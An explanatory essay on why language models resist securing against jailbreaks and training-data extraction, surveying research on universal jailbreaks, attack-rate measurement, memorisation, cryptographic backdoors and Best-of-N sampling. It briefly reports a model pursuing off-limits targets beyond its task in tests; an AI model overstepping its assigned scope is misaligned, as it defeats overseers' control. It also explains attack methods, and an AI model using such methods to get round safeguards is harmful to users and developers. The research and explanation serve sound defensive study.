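# Why language models are hard to secure against jailbreaks and training-data extraction

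## How chat models are trained, and what jailbreaks and data extraction are

Jailbreaking and training-data extraction are two ways of getting a language model to produce text that its developer tried to stop it from producing. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and can then write text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built on such models. Jailbreaking a chat model means getting it to answer a request it normally refuses, such as one for help with a weapon. Extracting training data means getting the model to reproduce passages of the text it learned from, which may include copyrighted books or private details. Both still happen, although developers have worked for years to prevent them.

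### Predicting the next token

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the text "The kettle began to", the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It might give 0.60 to "boil", 0.25 to "whistle", 0.05 to "hum", and spread the remaining 0.10 over all the others. A program picks one token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop is called next-token prediction, and it produces everything a chat model writes, including refusals.

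If the program always picks the most likely token, the same prompt gives the same answer every time, apart from small hardware effects. More often it draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "whistle" turns up about one time in four. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, stress that the model and its probabilities for a given text stay the same from one answer to the next, and only the draw differs. Those probabilities come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

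### Pretraining and safety training

Developers set the weights in stages, starting with pretraining. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, checks what probability it assigned to the token that came next, and adjusts the weights to make that probability slightly higher. It repeats this over an enormous corpus. Anthropic lists public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data among the training data for its 2026 model Claude Fable 5.

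Pretraining does not teach a model to treat a request as something to obey or decline. An article in the computing magazine ACM Queue calls the pretraining objective "oblivious to instructions". Given a question, a model fresh from pretraining may answer it or may continue with more questions, as in an exam paper. It continues a passage about nerve agents as readily as one about sourdough. If the prompt is the opening of a famous novel, the best continuation is the novel's next line. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) find it unsurprising that such models sometimes emit training text, since that is what they are trained to do.

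Further training turns this into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example conversations containing the replies it wants, including some refusals, and trains the model to predict those replies. In the next stage, learning from feedback, the model produces two answers to the same request, a person marks the better one, and the training program adjusts the weights to make that kind of answer more likely. Anthropic hires crowd workers for this "preference selection". When the developer wants a request declined, a refusal gets the better mark. Usually a second model learns to imitate the human marks so that the process can run at scale, and in some versions an AI model does the marking from the start, following written rules.

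"Safety training" means the part of training after pretraining that teaches a model to refuse requests. It adjusts the weights that pretraining produced, rather than starting over with a cleaner corpus. The resulting model may refuse questions it is able to answer, which makes its abilities hard to measure. For much of its testing on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic therefore used a "helpful-only" version of its model, with the harmlessness safeguards removed.

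### Safeguards around the model

Most people use a language model through a product in which other software checks the prompts and the answers. The most common check is a classifier safeguard, often a smaller model used only to judge whether a prompt or draft answer falls under a prohibited topic, and to block it if so. *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of Claude answering questions about mustard but not about mustard gas. It also notes that a student of nuclear physics may find ordinary questions blocked because of the words in them.

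Two models that Anthropic released in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, show how much depends on this outer layer. They have the same weights, but Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to vetted partners and Fable 5 to the general public, with added safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When one of Fable 5's new classifiers fires in the consumer apps, the system sends the request to an older, less capable Claude model and notifies the user.

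OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a safety account published before the company released its Astra model, describes a similar arrangement: trained refusals in the model, classifiers over the whole system, and detection work done afterwards, outside the live conversation. Some of the classifiers use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt, instead of text. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it judges to be high-risk.

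All of this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own machines. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model without the classifiers.

### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Many jailbreaks succeed by luck and produce only one embarrassing answer. Security researchers worry about the universal jailbreak, a single reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads jailbreak testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes a one-off toxic remark from a "recipe" that yields accurate harmful information every time. A serious misuse project needs many answers, so a method that has to be reinvented for each one is not much help.

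The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had examined.

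Academic papers more often give an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets a harmful answer. Two choices in how researchers measure this rate can greatly change the result.

One is the choice of judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data and put them to three open-weight models. A crude judge that counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success gave the attack a success rate of 96.0%. When the judge was a language model that also scored how specific and convincing each reply was, the rate was 2.7%. The researchers then read one model's replies and found that in 31 of 50 cases it had only translated the request back into English, which is not a refusal but doesn't help an attacker.

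The other is the number of tries. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

If *p* is 1%, a single attempt almost always fails, but at least one of 90 attempts succeeds about 60% of the time, even though the attack itself has not improved. Real attempts rarely fit this calculation exactly, but the effect also appears in experiments. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2, an old, small model from Meta, the same 50 requests in their original wording. In the main benchmark, no judge counted any successes. When the researchers drew 100 answers to each request, the stricter judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. That figure is rough because some of the answers were incoherent and nobody had checked the judge against human readers on them.

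An attack success rate can be interpreted only alongside the requests tested, the number of attempts allowed and the judge used to decide what counts as success. Two published rates may therefore not measure the same thing. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken the problem to comparing the three-year survival rate under one treatment with the two-year rate under another.

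### Memorisation and extraction

A model has memorised a passage when its weights encode the passage well enough to reproduce it. Extraction is getting the model to output that passage. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) insist on distinguishing the two because memorisation happens during training, so a user who later extracts the text is revealing something that was already there. They use "regurgitation" for a model outputting training text, whether or not the user wanted it to.

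Memorisation is a matter of degree, and a passage is memorised when the model gives a very high probability to each correct next token. The probability of the whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. If a model gives every correct next token a probability of 0.5, which would be a very good guess for ordinary prose, its chance of producing a particular run of 50 tokens is less than one in a quadrillion. At 0.99 per token, the chance is about 60%.

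In their experiments, Nasr and colleagues count text as memorized only if the model reproduces at least 50 tokens of it, about 38 words, exactly. This rule excludes learned facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and the ability to imitate an author's style. It also misses passages reproduced with only a comma changed, so later studies often accept near-verbatim copies.

Since the first extraction from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, researchers have mostly studied memorisation through what models output. They have little alternative because, according to Lemley and Cooper, even a model's developers typically do not know which text it retains or where in the weights that text is stored. Extracting a passage proves that the model memorised it, but a failed attempt does not prove that it didn't, since the prompt may have been the wrong one or a filter may have caught the output.

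### Leaks from the weights and leaks from the prompt

Besides its training text, a chat model can reveal text that the product adds to a user's message. This added text includes the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and often files, emails or web pages that the user has asked the model to work on. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says guardrails should keep a model from disclosing its training data or system prompt.

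Leaks from a model's prompt and leaks from its weights have little in common. The model receives the prompt word for word, so it can leak that text by copying it. The operator knows exactly what the prompt contains and can remove a password from future prompts. The weights contain a passage only if the model memorized it during training. Nobody has a list of the memorized passages, and removing one means changing the model. A leak from the weights exposes people who wrote the training data or appear in it, while a leak from the prompt exposes the operator or the user. Prompt leaks sometimes happen through prompt injection, in which a document the model reads contains hidden instructions from a third party.

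### Well-meaning, robust, secret

People use "safe" to describe three different properties of a model, and improving one does not by itself improve the others. A safe model may be one that does what its developer and users want when nobody is trying to misuse it, one that is robust and keeps to its limits when the user is hostile, or one that keeps data secret.

OpenAI had considerably strengthened the defences around GPT-5.6 against jailbreaks. It then tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of that generation, without its production safeguards on very hard hacking exercises. The simulated environment also contained tempting targets outside the assigned task. Although no hostile user was involved, the model pursued these off-limits targets in 56% of the tests. The conditions were artificial and the model had been instructed to develop exploits, so the figure does not describe normal use. Still, the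 robustness came largely from the layers around the model, which could not make the model itself behave well.

Astra, its successor, made no such attempts in the same tests, but a model that behaves well when no one is attacking it can still be jailbroken. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 59% of the time. About one request in twelve is still left for the outer layers to catch.

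Keeping training data secret is also a separate property from resisting jailbreaks. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to get four commercial models to recite *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 76.8% and 70.3% of the book almost word for word in reply to plain requests, without a jailbreak. GPT-4.1 did need a jailbreak, which the researchers found after 5,179 attempts, but it refused to continue after the first chapter and produced only 4.0% of the book. The researchers did not extract the rest, which the model may not have memorized. These were single runs with different settings for each model, and Ahmed and colleagues do not present them as a ranking.

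### Four explanations

There are four explanations for why it is hard to make models keep refusing under attack and to stop them reciting their training data. The first is that models are inscrutable. On this view, people cannot read from a model's weights what it contains or what it will do, so developers cannot find the weak points before attackers do. The second, statistical explanation is that a model is a learned probability distribution, which any prompt can shift, so developers can make unwanted text less likely but never impossible. The third is that safety training teaches a model to refuse requests that resemble its training examples but leaves the harmful knowledge and the memorised text in place. The fourth is that no filter can be complete against an adaptive attacker, one who studies a defence and adjusts the attack until it works. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*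 (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) likens this contest between attackers and defenders to the cat-and-mouse game of computer security.

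## The view that the difficulty is inscrutability

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei uses jailbreaks as one example of how little AI companies understand the models they sell. He writes that developers can put filters on a model, but there are a huge number of ways to trick it, and the only way to discover that one exists "is to find it empirically". In practice, that means trying prompts until one works. He thinks looking inside the model might let developers "systematically block all jailbreaks" and also establish what dangerous knowledge it holds.

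Amodei's argument is about knowledge such as how to make a biological weapon, but it applies equally to memorised text. Both are stored somewhere in the weights, and a developer who could look them up would not have to wait for an attacker to find them. On this view, jailbreaks and extraction are both hard to stop because developers cannot look up what the weights contain.

### Grown, not crafted

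Amodei quotes his co-founder Chris Olah as saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". A gardener who chooses the species, waters the plant and puts up a trellis determines roughly where the plant grows, but not its exact shape. Likewise, developers choose an architecture, data and a training method, but nobody chooses the billions of numbers that training produces.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hold the same view. They are best known for arguing that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. The second chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is titled "Grown, Not Crafted". The book's *Resources for Chapter 2* add that AIs violate many of the assumptions people make about human inventions, even though they are code running on computers.

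In a late-2025 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares contrasted language models with ordinary software. When an ordinary program misbehaves, its programmers can usually trace the fault to something they wrote and fix it. The Y2K bug, for example, was serious and widespread. Programmers had stored years as two digits, so computers would have treated 2000 as 1900, but they fixed the bug in time because they could find the code responsible. People also wrote the program that tunes a language model's weights, but, as Soares puts it, "The AI is the tuned numbers." When a model threatens a reporter, there is therefore no "misbehaving line of code" to find.

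Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have fully explained what every number in it meant. Interpretability is the research field that tries to work out what a model's internal numbers mean. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, another online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the field has reached less than a thousandth of that level of understanding.

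Their best example of progress also shows how limited that progress is. In late 2024, many chat models gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, looked at which activations were strongest in a small Llama model as it processed the question. Some were usually associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded at the demonstration, but noted that the repair took months of research and would have been trivial in a five-line Python program.

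Amodei says the weights are hard to read because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so most neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated things. Researchers call this superposition. Anthropic's researchers separated the jumble into cleaner units called features, and identified more than 30 million of them in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model from 2024. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, so by his estimate they had found perhaps 3%. Identifying the features also doesn't explain how the model uses them. Kahn (2025) reported in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI’s ‘black box’* that in March 2025 an expert needed several hours to trace how a model processed a prompt of a few dozen words.

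### The argument in four steps

The case for inscrutability as the cause of insecurity comes down to this:

1. What a model does depends on its weights, and nobody can read them.
2. So nobody can list the harmful things the model is able to do, or the passages it has memorised.
3. Developers therefore have to rely on testing, which covers only the prompts somebody tried.
4. So nobody can certify how the model will respond to all the others.

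There are a great many others. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a prompt of just ten tokens can take 100,000^10, or 10^50, different forms. Sampling helps less than one might hope. If a tester draws 3,000 prompts at random from ordinary traffic and sees no failure, the tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than one prompt in 1,000 fails, since

(1 − 0.001)^3000 ≈ 0.05.

That is useful to know about ordinary users, but an attacker searches for a prompt on which the model fails rather than drawing prompts at random.

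Developers in 2026 accept that this limits what they can promise. Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 before its launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to the model, apparently because of a reported jailbreak. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic replied that the reported method was narrow. It added that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, and that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant. The failed attacks are good evidence that a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 is hard to find, but they can't establish that none exists.

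When someone finds a jailbreak, the developer has no faulty line of code to correct. MIRI's 2026 memo *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* describes engineers patching local problems by trial and error, without much insight into the causes. It also says that people can jailbreak every AI to date, often within hours of its release. That is fair for one-off jailbreaks, but the testing of Fable 5 suggests that universal jailbreaks now take far longer to find.

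Two steps in the argument are open to dispute. It assumes that a developer who cannot read the weights can only test the model. It also suggests that a developer who could read them could certify the model, which does not follow.

### Unreadable weights and unverifiable behaviour

"Inscrutable" can mean that people cannot interpret a model's weights, or that nobody can verify its behaviour over all possible inputs. A system can be inscrutable in one sense but not the other, though the two are easy to conflate because large language models are inscrutable in both.

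A small neural network that receives twenty yes-or-no answers and returns a decision may have weights as meaningless to a human reader as those of any chatbot. But it has only 2^20 possible inputs, a little over a million, so a laptop can run them all and fully verify the network's behaviour.

Deep Blue was the opposite case, because its engineers knew what every number meant but could not have checked its move in every chess position. There are too many positions. A hostile programmer can deliberately widen this gap between understanding a program and checking its behavior. For example, a short program could behave normally unless its input contains a secret password, and store only a scrambled version of the password that nobody can unscramble. Anyone could read every line and see that some input triggers different behavior, but nobody could find that input by testing.

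### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Shortly before chatbots became popular, four cryptographers turned this idea into a theorem about machine learning in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications, but the company wants to sell approvals on the side. The bank can test the model on past applications and will find it accurate. They proved that the company can still build in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it flip the decision on any application by changing a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

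One of their two methods relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature checker to the model, and the checker treats part of each application as a message and part as a possible signature. Ordinary applications do not carry a valid signature, so the model handles them as before. When the company signs an application, the checker overrides the model and returns whatever answer the company wants. This works on any classifier. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one application on which the altered model differs from the original, even with access to all the weights.

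However, Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the checker itself. Someone able to read the weights could notice it and, in principle, remove it. Reading the weights would then succeed where any amount of testing fails, which is the kind of benefit Amodei hopes for.

No efficient algorithm can detect the other backdoor, even given every weight and all the training data. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and changes only how the random weights are drawn, so that they contain a faint pattern. Adding a secret key to any input then reverses the network's decision.

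The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The trainer is malicious and plants the backdoor deliberately.
- The model is a classifier that sorts inputs into categories, not a chatbot that writes text.
- The inspector has limited computing power. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, and an inspector with unlimited time could find the backdoor.
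- Certain mathematical problems are hard, which nobody has proved. The signature method needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. The random-number method needs the hardness of problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), on which much of post-quantum cryptography also rests. A variant for another type of one-layer network relies instead on the difficulty of finding a planted cluster in a random graph.

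Under these assumptions, the proof rules out any efficient test that reliably certifies a classifier as robust. Suppose a training method produces perfectly robust classifiers, so that no small change to an input ever causes an error. If a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor under that method, the trainer can produce another classifier in which every input has a small change that causes an error, and no efficient test can tell the two apart. An efficient test that certifies the robust classifier will therefore almost always certify the backdoored one too.

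The example separates the two senses even if being unable to detect the pattern in the weights is also a failure to read them. The designers of such a network can say what every weight is for. Further interpretability research would not reveal the pattern unless it also broke the cryptography, whereas Amodei hopes to cure a kind of ignorance that research can cure.

### How far the proof reaches

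Later work has extended the result and found limits to it. In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) built backdoors into transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Defenders cannot trigger these backdoors even with full access to the weights, although careful inspection may reveal that something is there.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended backdoors from networks with one hidden layer to networks with many. They also report, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, that an outsider without the key to the 2022 lattice-based backdoor can cause errors at least as well as the trainer can. In their own backdoor, the trainer has a large advantage, and the honest and tampered models are so alike statistically that even an inspector with unlimited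 computing power could not reliably tell them apart. The key lets the trainer find very different inputs that the model treats as almost identical. Their result implies that honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs, which no efficient algorithm can find. A network can therefore have flaws that nobody can feasibly locate, even if nobody planted them. However, the result requires networks that meet strict conditions, including a first layer of fixed random numbers, and language models are not built that way.

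How the attacker inserts the backdoor also matters. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who can only choose the labels on some of the training data. Such an attacker has to get the model to learn the trigger rule from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. Those examples may be hard to obtain in practice, and the argument is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

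These theorems do not explain the jailbreaks that people find in practice. A cryptographic backdoor is useless without the key, whereas outsiders with no special access routinely discover jailbreaks. The theorems do show that someone who can interpret a model's weights may still be unable to certify its behaviour.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, which is evidence against the assumption that security requires reading or testing. One example in the paper is a program that adds two numbers, *x* and *y*, but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. The user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results. After repeating this with fresh random numbers, the user takes the most common answer, which is almost certainly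 right, without ever learning which inputs were bad. The method works only where the correct answers have a simple mathematical structure, as sums do. Nobody knows of a comparable structure for the correct reply to an arbitrary prompt, so for language models the method remains a possibility in principle.

### What better reading should bring

If unreadable weights are the main obstacle, progress in reading them should bring large gains in security. Developers who can read the weights should be able to find jailbreaks without guessing the prompts, and to list a model's dangerous knowledge and memorised passages. They should also be able to see whether a patch for a jailbreak has removed the underlying weakness or only blocked one example of it.

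Amodei describes the goal as a "brain scan" that would reveal a wide range of problems, including weaknesses to jailbreaks. In 2025 he bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models within five to ten years, and he set Anthropic a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Josh Batson, a researcher at the company, told Kahn in March 2025 that within a year or two researchers would know more about how models think than about how people think.

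Amodei admits that there is still a gap "from abstract theory to practical value". Yudkowsky and Soares, who would welcome a billion dollars of spending on interpretability, warn that being able to read what happens inside an AI does not automatically let anyone arrange it as they like. A developer might see exactly why a jailbreak works and still have no way to stop it without damaging the model. To support the view, there would need to be evidence that developers who use interpretability stop attacks that get past developers who rely on prompts and filters alone, not just a better understanding of models' internals.

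## The view that the difficulty is statistical

On the statistical account, language models are hard to secure because they assign probabilities to next tokens, and those probabilities change with the prompt, which the attacker chooses. This would remain true even if the developer understood what every weight does.

People who call models insecure because they are "statistical" may mean any of these:

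- The program draws tokens at random, so a request that the model refuses nine times may get an answer the tenth time.
- The probabilities depend on everything in the prompt, including the parts an attacker wrote.
- The model learned its behaviour from examples, and nobody wrote down a rule for it to follow.

A program can be random, respond to what its user enters, or learn from examples, and it can have one of these properties without the others. A dice simulator is random, but users can't influence its rolls. A pocket calculator's answer depends on every key the user presses, but its engineers specified how it handles every sum. A spam filter may learn from examples and still give the same verdict on the same email every time. Randomness is the easiest of the three to test, because a developer can switch it off.

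### Switching off the randomness

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most likely token. Suppose that after a plainly harmful request, a model gives a probability of 0.97 to the token that begins a refusal and 0.03 to one that begins an answer. With random draws, about three such requests in a hundred get an answer, and at temperature 0 none do. But if an attacker finds a wording that shifts the probabilities to 0.45 and 0.55, the model will answer every time at temperature 0.

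In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) ran their tests at this setting. They used a standard method to train an open chat model to prefer safe answers, then gave it 100 harmful requests. It complied with none when asked plainly and with 61 under the most effective of ten published attacks.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested commercial models with an attack that makes small random changes to a request, keeping it readable, until some version gets a harmful answer. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the success rate by only 0.7% for Claude 3 Opus, and by 27.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest drop among the text models. Repeating the unchanged request at temperature 0 gained almost nothing, so the random changes to the prompt were supplying the variation that random sampling supplies at higher temperatures. When Hughes and colleagues reran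 their successful prompts at temperature 0, each tended either to work consistently or to fail consistently.

Random sampling gives an attacker extra chances, but jailbreaks still work without it. Models remain hard to secure because their responses depend on the prompt and because they learned how to respond.

### A small share of bad behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned the dependence on the prompt into a theorem. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, a well-behaved one, P₊, and a badly behaved one, P₋. Before anyone has typed a prompt, the bad source has a small weight α:

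P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊.

Treating a language model as a blend has some basis in how pretraining works. The corpus contains both courteous and vicious text, and a model of the whole corpus is in a sense a blend of models of its parts. Safety training shrinks α, the weight of the vicious part, but is assumed never to reduce it to zero.

A prompt changes the weights in the way that evidence changes a guess. Imagine a reader with an anonymous manuscript. It almost certainly comes from a courteous author, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that a spiteful one wrote it. A single spiteful sentence barely moves the reader's guess. After a page of them the reader is sure who the author is, and expects the next sentence to be spiteful too. For the mixture, the calculation is Bayes' rule. After a prompt *s*, the odds of the bad source against the good one are

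α/(1 − α) × P₋(*s*)/P₊(*s*).

Each sentence that the bad source is more likely to produce than the good one multiplies these odds by some factor. Wolf and colleagues write the typical factor as e^β, where e is about 2.72 and β measures how different the two sources are.

If α is one in a million and β is 1, each sentence multiplies the odds by e. After 10 such sentences the odds are about 22,000 times higher, but the bad source still has only 2% of the weight. Reaching even odds takes ln(1,000,000), or about 14, sentences. Reaching 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, takes another ln(99), or between four and five, for a total of about 18. Most of the attacker's text seems to have no effect, and then the model's behaviour changes within a few sentences.

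Now suppose much better safety training reduces α by a factor of a million, to one in a trillion. The model would behave far better on ordinary prompts, but the attacker would need only ln(1,000,000) more sentences, again about 14, or one more paragraph.

The theorem itself is about scores. Every sentence gets a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good). The bad source's average score never rises above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. Then for any margin ε, however small, there is a prompt of

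(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences after which the model's average score is below γ + ε. With the numbers above and a margin of 0.01, the formula gives about 20 sentences.

Several natural defences only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. A system prompt with instructions to behave well counts as evidence for the good source, and the attacker has to outweigh it with text in proportion to its length. In a conversation, the model's refusals also count as evidence for the good source, so an attacker who proceeds turn by turn has to write more in total than one who uses a single long prompt. If a developer generates 1,000 answers and shows only the best-behaved, the attacker needs about seven more sentences when β is 1.

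### What the theorem assumes

The theorem shows that a prompt can bring the model as close as an attacker likes to its bad source, so that the model behaves as that source does. It does not show, as readers often assume, that an attacker can bring any behaviour with a probability above zero as close to certainty as they like. If the bad source gives dangerous instructions in 30% of its replies, the theorem guarantees 30% and no more. If the bad source produces spiteful text but no chemistry, a longer prompt of this kind will not supply the chemistry. This limit gives a developer little protection, since an attacker who gets an answer 30% of the time can ask again.

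Anyone can write a probability distribution as a weighted sum of two others, so the mixture alone assumes very little. The more demanding conditions are that the bad source stays bad after every possible prompt and that its text stays distinguishable from the good source's text, by at least β per sentence, however long the text becomes. If the text from the two sources grows more and more alike, each further sentence has less effect, and the attacker may need a much longer prompt.

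Nobody knows how to extract such a source from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a stand-in. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained model, to behave badly. They then fed the copy's sentences to the original, whose replies turned bad after about three sentences. From stand-ins of this kind they estimate that ln(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20, which would mean even odds of bad behaviour after one to six sentences. These tests measured disagreeableness and hostility to immigration in a 2023 model. Getting a current model to explain a nerve agent is much harder, and nobody has measured α or β for that task.

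Wolf and colleagues found that β was about five times smaller in the version of Llama 2 without safety training. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out, so that each sentence of an attack has more effect, though they leave the question open.

The theorem also concerns only whether a prompt exists, while security depends on how hard that prompt is to find. A bank's system is not insecure just because there is a password that unlocks it. Wolf and colleagues partly address how to find the prompt, because their proof builds it by sampling from the bad source, and their stand-in for that source showed that an imperfect copy can be good enough. For a model that an attacker cannot fine-tune, the theorem gives no estimate of how long the search would take. It also doesn't cover defenses outside the model, such as a classifier that blocks a reply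 regardless of the probability the model gave it.

### Why there is something for a prompt to find

Wolf and colleagues assume that α is above zero. Su and colleagues offer a reason why it would be. They divide a prompt into a concept, which is its subject, such as how to bake a cake, and a query, which is the wording around the subject. Their first theorem is about pretraining and belongs to a family called PAC-Bayesian bounds. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and such a bound limits how much worse a trained model does on new data than on the data it learned from. With *n* training prompts, the expected gap is at most

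√[(KL + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*],

where KL measures how far training moved the model from its starting point and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With enough data the gap is small, so a model that imitates its training text well also imitates new text of the same kind well.

A language model trained to imitate a corpus also learns to imitate the harmful text in it. Suppose 1% of the prompts in a corpus have a harmful subject, and the model's average error over all prompts is 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if all the error fell on the harmful prompts, their average error could not exceed 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. So a model that imitates the whole corpus very well must also imitate the harmful part fairly well, unless that part is tiny. Removing harmful text from the corpus before training therefore weakens the argument. If the harmful share fell to 0.1% and the average error stayed the same,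 the limit would rise to 1, the maximum possible error. Training a model to fit the corpus also leads it to memorise some passages.

Their second theorem, headed "Jailbreak is unavoidable", concerns a model after safety training and is less convincing. Su and colleagues treat the model's probabilities for all possible answers to a harmful request as a point in a space with one dimension for each answer. Part of that space is a "harmful zone", where the harmful answers together have more than some small probability *p*, so an attacker can expect to get one in about 1/*p* tries. The attacker can move the point a distance ε towards the harmful zone by changing the query, but may not change the concept. In a space with so many dimensions, nearly every point lies close to the zone's boundary, so even a small ε is usually enough to cross it.

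But the theorem assumes that rewording a request moves the model towards harm, which is much of what a theory of jailbreaks ought to explain. It also assumes that safety training leaves the harmful answers available. If training has concentrated models tightly in the safest region of the space, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of a jailbreak falls below zero and guarantees nothing.

Su and colleagues drew a practical lesson from it. Ordinary preference training penalises a model for drifting from its starting version, which still gives harmful answers some probability. They changed the training so that, for harmful requests only, the model is compared with how the starting version responds to a safer form of the request. Average attack success fell from 42% to 37% on one set of requests and from 28% to 21% on another, with a slight loss of helpfulness.

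### Repeated sampling

An attacker who cannot find a good prompt can try many weak ones instead. If each try independently has a 0.1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 1,000 tries works is about 63%.

Success rates averaged over many requests do not follow this formula. Hughes and colleagues tested 159 harmful requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model complied with 0.6% of them when each was asked once, without alteration. With 100 altered versions of each request, the attack succeeded on 41% of the requests, and with 10,000 versions it succeeded on 78%. If every request had the same chance of success per try, a chance that gave 41% after 100 tries would give almost 100% after 10,000.

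The negative logarithm of the success rate roughly followed a power law, falling in proportion to *N*^−*b*, where *N* is the number of tries and *b* is a constant that differs between models. For text models, the first 1,000 tries were enough to forecast the result after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4%.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains where the pattern comes from. It reanalysed the same data one request at a time and found that each request follows the formula for independent tries. The chance of success per try varies between requests, and for some it is extremely small. Suppose half the requests have a chance of 1% per try and the other half 0.001%. After 1,000 tries the attack has succeeded on nearly all of the first half and about 1% of the second, or about 50% overall. If every request had the average chance,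 the figure would be 99%. The hard requests slow the rise in the overall success rate, and with a suitable spread of difficulty the result is a power law. Llama 3 8B was an exception that fits this explanation. Every request eventually succeeded against it, so there were no extremely hard requests to slow the rise, and its success rate rose faster than any power law.

Tries that share a wording also tend to succeed or fail together, so they are not independent. When Hughes and colleagues reran successful prompts at temperature 1, the prompts worked only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model, so most of them had succeeded by luck and were not reliable. Those rates are still far higher than the success rate of a newly altered prompt. Varying the wording is therefore more effective, and over 500 tries on three of the models, it succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as repeating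 the identical request.

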